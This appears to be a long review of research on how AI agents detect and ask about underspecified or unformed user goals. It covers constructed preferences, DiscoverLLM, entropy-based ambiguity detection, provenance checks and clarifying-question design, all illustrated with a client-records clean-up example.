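People tend to start by asking for a compromised version of what they need. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to be working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. A precise request therefore doesn't prove that the user has settled on a goal. Someone who writes "Delete everything from before 2020" may only have a general unease about how much their organisation keeps.

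Taylor also observed that people who can't define what they want can often discuss why they need it. In the example, the agent could ask what prompted the clean-up. If the user replies that an insurer has asked how much client data the firm holds, the cut-off date is still open, but it is now clear what the decision is about and who at the firm should make it. This part of Taylor's paper draws on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists, while the four levels come from earlier work, including his own. He noted that there was no quantitative data on the process.

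Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, describe an "anomalous state of knowledge" (ASK), in which someone recognises that they don't know enough to solve a problem but generally can't say what information would help. The search systems of the time looked for documents that matched the request, which works well only if the user can name every relevant aspect of the problem. Belkin and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because people turn to such a system when they lack that knowledge. They proposed that users describe the problem in an interview, from which the system would build a network of associated words. They also expected the user's view of the problem to change with each exchange.

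Only two of the 35 people in the design study had a state of knowledge that seemed suited to ordinary matching. The other 33 did not necessarily have unformed goals. A user may be certain that the firm should keep data only as long as privacy law allows, but not know how long that is. That user needs research rather than help with a decision.

For Taylor and for Belkin and colleagues, a need or a problem exists before anyone asks about it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while someone is eliciting it. One experiment took place in a Las Vegas casino, where players considered two bets:

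- An 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- A 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first. If players had arrived with a settled preference between the bets, they should have put the higher price on the one they chose.

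The effect also appears outside gambling. When people compared better air quality with an upgraded computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher monetary value on the computer. Slovic applies this view to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A user who has read hundreds of summaries may well have a stable preference about their length, but erasing ten years of client records is the kind of decision Slovic means. An agent that asks "How many years?" could get a different answer from one that shows two lists and asks which is better, and neither answer is necessarily the user's real preference.

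### How DiscoverLLM models an unformed goal

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this idea into a method for training models. In its motivating example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, and the user can't say. After seeing one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

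The model represents what the user wants as a set of trees, each running from a general intent to more specific ones. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat" and "set indoors". If *I*ₜ is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn *t*, and *R*(*I*ₜ) contains the undiscovered intents directly below them, then

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {intents in *R*(*I*ₜ) that the assistant's response engages}.

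A response engages an intent by asking about it specifically or by including something that satisfies it. Users can state only the intents they have already formed (*I*ₜ). For example, a user who knows their poem needs a pet but hasn't thought of a cat can't answer "What type of pet?", though they will recognise that a cat fits when they see one in a draft.

Related options that don't match an intent can also help the user discover it. Each one adds 0.25 to the response's score, and every intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A response with a dog and a rabbit scores 0.5, which is too low, so the threshold drops by 0.5 to 0.1. A hamster in the next response scores 0.25, which passes the new threshold. "Cat" then moves from undiscovered to emerging, and the user can hint at it without naming it. Another step of the same kind moves it to discovered.

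Kim and colleagues build the trees from finished stories, articles and drawings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the requirements that each piece meets, makes them gradually more general and arranges them in trees, with an average of about 27 intents per piece. Gemini 3 Flash then simulates the user.

The reward for each response is the number of newly discovered intents minus a penalty for length:

reward = |*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ| − min(λ × max(0, tokens − τ), 1).

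For most of the training, λ is 0.001 and τ is 250, so a response of 750 tokens that uncovers two intents earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Kim and colleagues use this reward to select good responses for a model to imitate and to form pairs of better and worse responses for it to learn from. In one version, they train the model on the reward directly. The formula rewards a model for recognising that an intent is unformed only insofar as this leads to more useful responses.

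### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. The table gives the percentage of intents that the simulated user had discovered by the end, excluding intents that every model uncovered or that none did. The last column shows results for the most fully trained version of each model. CollabLLM is an earlier version of Llama that its developers trained mainly to ask clarifying questions.

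| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, told to help users discover intents | CollabLLM | DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.7 |

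Training raised the score in five of the six rows, by two to seven points over the better untrained version. More discovery didn't always produce better work. In creative writing, Llama's final piece met 28.4% of the specific requirements, down from 30.0%.

Telling Llama to help users discover their intents lowered its score on all three tasks, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Qwen offered concrete options instead and did somewhat better in both kinds of writing. This is a useful warning about prompts, but it isn't independent evidence that real users can't answer such questions, because the rules of the simulation forbid the simulated users from answering them.

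Kim and colleagues also varied the simulation by having other models play the user and by changing some of the rules. The trained Llama stayed 2.8 to 4.4 points ahead of the best alternative on average. Every variation kept the rule that users can't state what they haven't discovered.

Evidence from real users is weaker. In the same study, 75 people recruited online each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with the instruction. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave a high rating with the trained model than with the untrained one. Participants using the trained model did reach high satisfaction earlier in the conversation. Some said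 it anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised". Kim and colleagues don't report checking whether participants' goals were unformed when they started.

### Latent goals and constructed goals

DiscoverLLM is limited in what it can show about unformed goals because it assumes that intents are latent, meaning that the user is already disposed towards them and only needs to see them. Each tree of intents comes from a finished piece, so the right answer exists before the conversation begins, as it does in benchmarks that delete details from complete requests. The only difference is that the simulated user cannot state the answer yet. DiscoverLLM acknowledges that real users may start with no direction at all and construct their intents during the conversation.

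The second assumption is that users keep every intent they discover. Kim and colleagues checked this in their 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. The true number may be higher, because people reviewed only the cases that a language model had flagged as likely. The tasks were also low-stakes and short, averaging about 15 minutes. The user with the client records changed direction after seeing just two lists.

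A low rate of reversals doesn't support the first assumption. A user may have no view about rhyme until the assistant suggests it, then stick with rhyme for the rest of the conversation. The transcript would look the same as if they had wanted rhyme all along.

### Signs that a goal is unformed

An agent can't observe whether a user has formed a goal, so it has to infer this from signs in the conversation. No published study appears to have tested any of the signs below as a detector. The table separates signs that researchers have observed in real people from signs that are only plausible.

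| Sign | Evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers "I'm not sure" or "something different" | Plausible; DiscoverLLM's simulated users do this by design | The user lacks a fact, misunderstood the question or doesn't mind |
| The user's criteria change after each draft | Seen in people grading model outputs | A draft exposed a problem that the user hadn't foreseen |
| The user reverses an earlier instruction | Seen in 4 of 75 writing conversations | The user misspoke or learned something new |
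| The user approves incompatible options | Plausible; Slovic's gamblers did something similar | Either option would do |
| The user can't say what the result is for | Plausible; follows from Taylor's levels | The user is passing on someone else's request |

The best evidence concerns changing criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people setting up automatic checks on model outputs, participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to work out those criteria. Grading led them to change or refine the criteria, an effect the study calls criteria drift. Stable criteria don't prove that the goal is settled, since some participants gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with their earlier grades.

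Drift may also reflect the drafts more than the user. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some criteria became less common after people reviewed outputs, and raises the possibility that people were responding to those particular outputs. Users may also revise a request because they have learned what the tool can do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes this among people using AlphaEvolve, an AI agent for mathematical discovery, who refined their problem statements as they came to understand the system better.

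When users approve something other than what they said they wanted, this is weaker evidence of an unformed goal than it seems. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of 29,347 model responses. People who prioritised an attribute favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of the same attribute. A user who asks for a "concise" draft and then approves a long one may have a stable preference but describe it badly.

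The clarity of a request is also a poor guide to whether the user has formed a goal. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) includes a scale on which human coders rate the clarity of the goal in a user's prompts, from absent to high. The top rating requires a clear purpose and at least two further details, such as the audience and the format. The scale measures how explicitly the user states a goal, so someone with a settled goal who writes a single line would score low, and someone who fills in details without much thought could score high.

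### No measured detection rate

Nobody appears to have measured how often models recognise an unformed goal, with either real or simulated users. The nearest evidence is Kim and colleagues' analysis of how their models alternated between offering a single draft and exploring with questions or several options. In creative writing, 91% of the untrained Qwen's three-turn sequences consisted entirely of single drafts, while most of the trained versions mixed the two. But the analysis doesn't show whether the models began exploring when the user was unsure and stopped when the user was sure, which a detection rate would have to measure.

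There is a little evidence about the opposite error, treating a settled goal as unformed. Kim and colleagues tested the trained Llama on a document-editing task in which the simulated user had a complete text in mind. The trained model's final documents scored 0.274 for similarity to that text, compared with 0.239 for the next best version. The training at least didn't make the model worse at serving users who know what they want.

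A proper test would need to establish which users have settled goals before the conversation starts. This is difficult because asking people to describe a goal may cause them to form one. Researchers could have each person both choose between results and state a value, as in Slovic's experiments, and count the goal as unsettled if the two answers conflict. They could also ask only a random half of the participants these questions, to see whether answering them changes how the conversation goes.

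Until someone runs such a test, an agent should treat a single sign as a reason to find out more. "I'm not sure" can mean that the user would have to look something up, that any value would do, or that they haven't decided. Only the last is an unformed goal, and many users could say which they mean. Two objections that appeal to different purposes, as in the dialogue about the client records, seem to be stronger evidence of an unformed goal than one hesitant answer.

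### When the agent's options shape the goal

An agent that helps a user form a goal also influences which goal they form. *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that generative AI is not a neutral vehicle for intention, and cites several studies suggesting that it makes people's intentions more alike. Kim and colleagues are also concerned that the options models produce lack variety, and that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result once they have seen one. Their simulation can't measure how serious these problems are, because a simulated user adopts only intents that are already in the tree. An assistant could lead a real user to a preference they would never have formed otherwise, and the conversation would look like a successful discovery.

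One reply is that any help shapes the goal to some degree. A librarian told Taylor, "We redefine the problem to match the search strategy", and the person asking usually didn't know enough about the files to object. Slovic's evidence suggests that there may be no neutral way to ask. Even "How many years?" steers the user towards a rule based on age, when the firm might do better to sort its records by whether a client has agreed to further contact. Slovic also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients construct their preferences in response to the treatment options a doctor presents, the doctor is helping to construct them, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple guidelines for this.

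The reply shows that an agent can't avoid influencing the user, but some kinds of help leave the user much freer than others. A list of three cut-off dates assumes that the firm should delete something. A list that also includes archiving the records, or leaving them alone until the partners have decided, still reflects the agent's choices, but it lets the user reject that assumption. Scale also matters, because different librarians would redefine a problem in different ways, whereas a widely used model may offer much the same options to every firm that asks.

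## One detection method for all types or one for each

Listing readings, checking a schema, going through a checklist and watching for signs of an unformed goal are separate procedures, and a builder has to set up and maintain each one. A single method that caught every type of gap would be much simpler. The main candidate is sampling:

1. Run the model several times on the same request without letting it act.
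2. Group the results that amount to the same thing.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the results agree and grows as they spread out.
4. Flag the request if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

Sampling needs no schema, no list of types and no access to the model's internals. If a request leaves something open, the model has to fill it in, and different runs may fill it in differently. This applies equally to a word with two meanings and to a missing date.

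Results can also differ between runs because the model doesn't know the answer. If a user asks when the firm was founded, and half the runs give 1987 and the other half 1992, the request is clear and asking the user to clarify it wouldn't help. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the request aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance epistemic. Conversely, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports earlier research which found that measures of consistency between answers lose nearly all their power to predict a model's errors when the questions are ambiguous.

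### Separating an unclear request from missing knowledge

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed an early solution. One model writes several clarifications of the request, such as "This country refers to the US" for the question "Who is the president of this country?" A second model, which may be the same one, then answers the question several times with each clarification attached. If *X* is the request, *C* the clarification and *Y* the answer, the total entropy splits into two parts:

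H(*Y* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + E[H(*Y* | *X*, *C*)].

The term I(*Y*; *C* | *X*) measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and Hou and colleagues use it to score ambiguity. The remaining term is the average uncertainty once the request is clear, which mostly reflects missing knowledge.

Suppose the two possible clarifications, France and Germany, are equally likely and the model knows both presidents. Its answers have one bit of total entropy, all from the choice of country. The question about the firm's founding year also produces one bit, but the model guesses between 1987 and 1992 however the question is reworded, so the ambiguity score is zero.

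Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 trivia-style questions from AmbigQA and on AmbigInst, a set of instructions they built with ChatGPT. The table gives each method's AUROC in percent, the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen ambiguous item above a randomly chosen clear one (50 for guessing).

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers alone | 54.9 | 66.0 |
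| Asking the model how likely the input is to be ambiguous | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| Clarification ensembling | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| The same, with the datasets' own clarifications | 89.8 | 96.7 |

Splitting the entropy clearly helped. The last row suggests that most of the remaining error came from failing to generate the right clarifications. Scores on AmbigInst were probably higher partly because Hou and colleagues made its ambiguities very explicit and used the same family of models to write both the instructions and the clarifications.

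Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, use a different method called Intent-Sim. The model writes one clarifying question and simulates ten user replies to it. A smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the score. For example, the French translation of "There, on the trunk" depends on what kind of trunk the speaker means. In 60% of the simulated replies it was part of a car and in 40% a piece of luggage, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits.

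Intent-Sim's simulated replies concern what the user meant, so a model can produce them without knowing the answer to the original question. Most gaps in the model's factual knowledge therefore don't affect the score. But Zhang and Choi want to find requests where clarification would improve the result, and Intent-Sim doesn't check whether the model can answer once it has the clarification.

Each method could request clarification for a fixed share of the inputs and was scored on how much of the total possible improvement it captured. When the share is 10%, choosing inputs at random captures 10% of the improvement on average. Intent-Sim captured between 6% and 24% across six combinations of task and model, averaging about 14%, while the entropy of the answers alone averaged about 13%. Intent-Sim had the best AUROC in four of the six combinations, but never exceeded 63%. The models were GPT-3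 and Llama 2, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would simulate users.

### Whether to compare answers at all

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that clarification ensembling is flawed because it relies on answers. They prove that if every interpretation has exactly one answer and no two interpretations share one, the spread of answers equals the spread of interpretations, so the answers add nothing. When this condition fails, answers can mislead in two ways. A model that can answer only one interpretation may give that answer for all of them, which hides the ambiguity. A model with unreliable factual recall may change its answer when a clarification changes only the wording, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

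One paper proposes a method in which the model writes clarifications without answering anything, then those with the same meaning are grouped and the entropy of the groups is calculated. Its average AUROC over three benchmarks was only slightly higher than that of methods that use answers (63.3% compared with 60.9%), but it needed between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens.

An agent has a reason to keep comparing results. Nahum and colleagues count "the tallest building in the world" as ambiguous even if the same building is tallest whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, since the difference could matter later in the conversation. But if two readings of "old client records" select the same files, an agent would need to ask only if the user added "and do the same every month", because the two readings might select different files next month. An agent can therefore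 compare interpretations to find possible gaps and compare results to decide which gaps matter now.

### Ambiguity relative to a model

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the number of valid answers that a particular model can give. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and a model may be able to give both answers or only one.

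They also define what counts as a clarification. It must have a single answer, that answer must be valid for the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as one. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, it follows that answers and groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one. A model should therefore be able to go from an answer to a clarification and back again. Their method, CircleClar, tests this:

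1. Ask the model six times to list all plausible answers, and merge the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this answer would be the only correct one.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten question ten times.
4. Keep the original answer if it comes back more often than any other and in at least 60% of the attempts.

The model should say that it doesn't know if no answer survives, answer if one survives, and ask the user if two or more do. This can separate ignorance from ambiguity because an answer that the model made up often won't recur.

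Which method scores higher depends on the model. Tang and colleagues compared the surviving answers with the correct set on 100 questions whose annotations they had corrected by hand, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored 74.1 and clarification ensembling 63.9. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 68.9 and clarification ensembling, the older method, 77.9, though Tang and colleagues had tuned the older method's threshold for each model and dataset. On 100 clear questions, CircleClar recovered exactly the right set 84% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 68% with the small Qwen3-4B, so its false-alarm rates were at most 16% and 32%.

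Tang and colleagues report that most rival methods, including clarification ensembling and Intent-Sim, performed close to chance at detecting model ambiguity. This counts less against those methods because they were designed to separate ambiguous wording from clear wording. The main question sets seem to contain only questions that are ambiguous in the world sense, so the test was instead to pick out those for which a model had learned at least two answers.

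The corrections also cast doubt on scores from the original AmbigQA. Its annotators marked "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?" as ambiguous by writing versions for different years, although the question asks about the present. Any method tested on these labels loses marks for correctly classifying such questions as unambiguous.

Model ambiguity is a sensible target for a chatbot that has to decide what it can usefully say, but a risky one for an agent. A model that knows only the 2016 film would follow the rule and answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film would get the wrong answer without any warning. Similarly, an agent that has found only one of two people called Sam would email that one. A request is still underspecified even if the agent is unaware of an alternative, because underspecification depends on what the user might have meant. Tang and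 colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model can recognise but not answer, though an agent should often ask about these.

### What sampling misses

The methods above handle ignorance differently, but all of them look for variation in a model's output. Suppose an agent drafts 20 plans for "Clean up the old client records and send Sam a summary." The table shows three choices from those plans, along with a made-up but plausible account of what users want.

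| Choice | The 20 plans | Entropy | What users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or correct | 12 delete, 8 correct | 0.97 bits | Some want each |
| Backup | None makes one | 0 bits | 12 in 20 want one |
| Name of the summary file | 10 use "summary", 10 use "client_summary" | 1 bit | Hardly anyone minds |

Sampling detects the double meaning of "clean up", but it gives the highest of the three scores to the file name, which isn't a gap. The backup gets the lowest possible score even though users split 12 to 8 on it, the same as the split among the plans on deleting (an entropy of 0.97 bits in both cases).

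Disagreement between samples reveals a gap only where the model's own defaults vary. Let *d*(*v*) be the share of the model's plans that use a value *v*, and *u*(*v*) the share of users writing this request who want it. Sampling estimates the entropy of *d*, but whether there is a gap depends on *u*. If the model always picks the same value, the entropy of *d* is zero regardless of *u*.

Drawing more samples helps only if the model's default varies at least a little. If 5% of the model's plans include a backup, the chance that none of 20 plans includes one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 plans, the chance is under 1%. If the model never plans a backup, no number of samples will reveal the gap.

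Sampling clarifications or simulated users can find some gaps that sampling plans would miss, because a model may write "Should I keep a backup?" as a clarification even if it would never write it unprompted. But these methods will still miss that gap if none of the samples mention backups. Intent-Sim is especially narrow for a request with several gaps, because it writes only one question. If that question is about the meaning of "clean up", none of the simulated replies will reveal that there are two Sams.

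The four types fare differently under sampling:

- Lexical ambiguity shows up if the model sometimes picks each meaning, which Yang and colleagues' comparison of program pairs suggests it often doesn't.
- Referential ambiguity shows up only if the agent has seen more than one candidate.
- A missing parameter shows up if the model invents different values, as it might for a cut-off date. It stays hidden if every plan relies on the same tool default.
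- An unstated preference usually stays hidden, because the model tends to have one habitual way of doing the task.

Sampling cannot detect an unformed goal because the samples depend only on the request and the context, which can be identical whether or not the user has decided on a goal.

Another objection is that sampling takes too many model calls when an agent works in many steps. Drawing 20 samples at each of 15 steps takes 300 calls. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* avoids this by having the agent write two scores alongside each action: its confidence in the action, and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, the software replaces the action with a question to the user. On the paper's household tasks, this raised the average F1 for asking by 73% compared with a prompt that requested a single confidence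 score.

A score of this kind can be high even when 20 plans would all agree, so it can detect gaps that sampling would miss. But the model has to detect the gap unaided, and models tend to be overconfident. The details missing from those tasks were also fairly obvious, so the gain doesn't show that an agent would report uncertainty about a backup.

### Tracing an action to what the user supplied

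She and colleagues start from the agent's action instead of the spread of its plans. Before a tool call that would change something, their software, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to look for evidence in the request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. It has three stages and blocks the action if any of them fails:

1. The tool must suit the step that the agent says it is carrying out.
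2. Each value in the call must follow from something in the request or an earlier result. The value needn't appear word for word, so $1,700 can follow from two months' rent at $850.
3. No other action may have equally good support. The model searches for alternatives without seeing the proposed action, so that it won't simply defend it.

This approach can work even when the model always picks the same default. If an agent sets `before_date` to 1 January 2020 in all 20 plans, sampling shows no variation, but the second stage can still detect that nobody supplied the date.

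She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler versions. One prompts a model to judge directly whether the action matches what the user intended, and the other puts all the provenance questions in one prompt. The table gives averages over 11 models, in percent. The Agent-SafetyBench requests lack necessary information, and WorkBench contains workplace tasks.

| Method | Wrong actions missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Wrong actions missed, WorkBench | Sound actions blocked, Agent-SafetyBench | Successful runs blocked, WorkBench |
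|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 44.3 | 32.4 | 10.9 | 31.2 |
| Provenance, one prompt | 14.7 | 20.9 | 12.0 | 36.8 |
| Provenance, three stages | 2.1 | 18.7 | 14.5 | 13.0 |

The 2.1% is striking, but the figure beside it for sound actions comes from only 34 runs. If one in five actions rested on an unjustified assumption, about 63% of ProvenanceGuard's interventions on such tasks would be correct at these rates, compared with 56% for direct judgment. The last column only approximates the false-alarm rate, because a run can match the expected result by luck when the request was unclear.

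The definitions imply that provenance can catch some types of gap, most clearly invented parameters. Ambiguity is harder to catch because the third stage checks only for other ways to carry out the current step in the agent's plan. If that step is "clean up the records", the software should block a deletion, because correcting the records is an alternative. If the agent has already written "delete the old records" in its plan, correcting them no longer counts as an alternative, and the software misses the ambiguity. She and her colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken plan can justify an action. Similarly, the software can detect a second Sam only if an earlier search returned both.

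The method mostly misses unstated preferences. When the agent leaves `keep_backup` out of the call, there is no value to trace. The third stage doesn't help either, at least by the formal definition, because an alternative counts only if there is evidence for its values. Deleting the records with a backup doesn't count, since nobody mentioned a backup, though a model applying the rule loosely might still raise that option.

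The software does not trace text that the agent composes, such as the summary for Sam, so it would miss a summary that names clients against the user's wishes. It can also miss an unformed goal, because it can trace a cut-off date to "Five years, I suppose".

### How general and specific detectors compare

Most of the experiments above compare one general method with another, so they don't show whether a schema check finds more missing dates than sampling does, or whether a checklist finds more unstated preferences. The two versions of the provenance method by She and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because both look for the same three faults and differ mainly in whether one prompt covers all three.

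Separate stages missed far fewer wrong actions than the single prompt on the requests with missing information. On WorkBench, the single prompt missed fewer for five of the 11 models, but it blocked nearly three times as many successful runs on average. This is moderate evidence that a model judges better when it considers one kind of fault at a time. The comparison doesn't test the four types, because all three stages rely on the same idea of evidence and none covers unformed goals. A fuller test would run sampling, a schema check and a checklist on the same requests, including clear ones, and report recall for each type.

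For now, the better argument for using several detectors is that they fail in different cases, so one may catch a gap that another misses. Sampling depends on how the model tends to respond, a schema depends on what the tool's author marked as required, and a checklist depends on what earlier users complained about.

### A combined procedure

The detectors work best in an order that lets each one use what the earlier ones found. The table shows this for the client records.

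| Step | What it adds | What it finds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up references | Candidates that the wording doesn't reveal | Two people called Sam |
| 2. Check the schema | Required values that nobody has supplied | No value for `before_date` |
| 3. Sample plans | Choices on which the model wavers, including ones that nobody listed in advance | Delete or correct |
| 4. Go through the attribute checklist | Choices on which the model never wavers but users differ | No backup; three clients with unpaid invoices |
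| 5. Watch for signs of an unformed goal | Whether the user has an answer to give | Objections to both five years and ten |

The lookup comes first because the other steps need its results. Unless the agent has seen both Sams, it will write all 20 plans for the same one. The schema check takes very little compute and reveals a missing date before the model can invent one. If the sampled plans later include a tool the agent hadn't considered, the agent should run the schema check on that tool too.

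In step 3, the agent should hold fixed everything that the first two steps settled, so that any remaining disagreement is about something still open. It should also calculate the entropy of each choice separately, because twenty complete plans will almost always differ somewhere, and the agent can't work out what to ask about from a single score for the whole plan. Where the plans differ, the agent can compare their effects, which removes the name of the summary file from the list.

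Step 4 covers the zero-entropy case in the entropy example, because a checklist records where users differ even if the model's plans don't. If sampled plans keep differing on a choice that matters to users, the builder can also add that choice to the checklist as a new attribute.

Step 5 has to come last because most of the signs appear only in the user's replies. It also shows whether an empty `before_date` is a missing value or a decision the user hasn't made.

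The agent needs somewhere to keep its list of findings. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of agents that query databases, had agents explore the data, rank their clarifying questions and ask them before writing the final query. The agents asked fewer questions than they had planned. After a few replies or some further exploration, they often went straight to the query and stopped mentioning the remaining questions in their reasoning, though they had neither resolved them nor judged them irrelevant. The harness should therefore store the list outside the conversation and block any irreversible action until every item has an answer, a source or a recorded reason for dropping it. The harness can also run a provenance check at that point to catch values that the agent made up after step 2.

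Running several detectors also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of the five steps wrongly flagged 5% of clear requests, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag about 23%. Before asking the user anything, the agent should merge findings about the same choice and drop those that wouldn't change the result.

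## Matching the question to the gap

The agent now has a list of things it couldn't settle: what "clean up" means, which Sam should get the summary, the cut-off date, the backup, and perhaps what the firm wants its records for. No single form of question suits them all, because the user knows something different about each. The user knows which Sam they meant and can say so in a word. They may never have thought about a backup, but will probably know which of the two outcomes they want once they see them side by side.

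| Type | Form of question | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | A choice between named readings | "Should I delete the old records or correct the errors in them?" | "Shall I go ahead and clean up the records?" |
| Referential ambiguity | A choice between named candidates | "Which Sam should get the summary, the one on the client team or the one in accounts?" | "Can you clarify the recipient?" |
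| Missing parameter | A direct question for the value, with a proposed default | "How many years of records should I keep? The last clean-up kept seven, so I suggest seven." | "Is there anything else I should know?" |
| Unstated preference | A comparison of concrete results | "I can keep a copy of the 1,240 deleted records for 90 days, so that you can recover one, or keep no copy, so that the firm holds less personal data. Which do you prefer?" | "Do you have any preferences about the deletion?" |
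| Unformed goal | Drafts or contrasting options | "One draft keeps all former clients and corrects their addresses. The other deletes everyone who left over five years ago. Is either close, or should I leave the records alone for now?" | "What is your goal for the client records?" |

For an ambiguous word or name, the agent has already written out the possible readings to find the ambiguity, so it only has to show them to the user. If it instead asks "Shall I go ahead and clean up the records?" and the user says yes, it still doesn't know whether to delete the records or correct them.

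A list of choices works less well for a missing parameter, because a date can take thousands of values and the user may already have one in mind. The direct question lets them state it. The proposed default helps a user with no firm view, but it needs a reason the user can check. A single earlier clean-up is enough evidence to suggest a value for `before_date`, but not to fill it in without asking. "Is there anything else I should know?" fails because a user who realised the date was missing would probably have given it.

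A general question about preferences fails for a similar reason. Someone who takes a backup for granted will answer "No, just delete them." The comparison explicitly mentions the backup and states the downside of each choice.

A user with an unformed goal can't describe the result they want but can react to a draft, as DiscoverLLM's simulated users are designed to do. The model can still usefully ask one open question, "What prompted the clean-up?"

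If an agent can't tell whether the user has an unstated preference or hasn't yet formed a goal, it can start by asking the user to compare two options, then move on to drafts if the user objects to both.

### Open questions, yes/no questions and examples

Most research on question forms concerns preferences. An early paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), had models generate three kinds of query: open-ended questions, yes/no questions and edge cases, which are concrete situations for the user to accept or reject, such as a particular article they might want to read. The models were prompted to write the most informative query they could, on an aspect that earlier queries hadn't covered.

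For the client records, the three forms might be:

- Open-ended: "How should I decide which records to delete?"
- Yes/no: "Should I keep the records of clients who owe us money?"
- Edge case: "This client left nine years ago and still owes £40. Should I delete the record?"

Only the open-ended question could bring up something the agent hadn't considered, such as a pending lawsuit, but the user has to think of it. The agent learns most from a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, and little when it is already fairly sure of one. An edge case is easy to judge and tests the rule where it is most likely to fail. However, the agent still doesn't learn the user's reason, because a user who says "keep it" may be thinking of the debt or may consider nine years too recent.

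The choice of example also matters. An agent that asks the user to compare a five-year cut-off with a six-year one may learn little if the user's concern is unpaid invoices. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) presents OPEN, a method that keeps an explicit estimate of the user's preferences and uses the uncertainty in that estimate to choose which pairs of options to compare. These comparisons led to better predictions of people's preferences than comparisons that a language model chose alone. OPEN also predicted preferences better than a prompted language model when both had the answers to the same questions, so part of the benefit came from how it used the answers.

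*Is That Clear?* reports a more recent experiment with 180 real users making everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Each question offered two options and stated a benefit and a downside of each, much like the backup question in the table above. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement displayed on the screen.

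| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more recommendations, partly with good reason, because the recommendations followed the preferences they had just stated. But they accepted more recommendations that broke a requirement too, especially when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of those, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. In one scenario, a user who chose to install the lock themselves could get a plan that included self-installation but had the lock arriving in two weeks instead of the required one.

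The experiment compared asking with not asking, so it can't show whether options with trade-offs work better than open questions. It does show a side effect that builders should plan for. A user who has just chosen a 90-day backup may only skim the list of records due for deletion, so the agent should check the list against every stated limit itself and repeat those limits next to the final confirmation.

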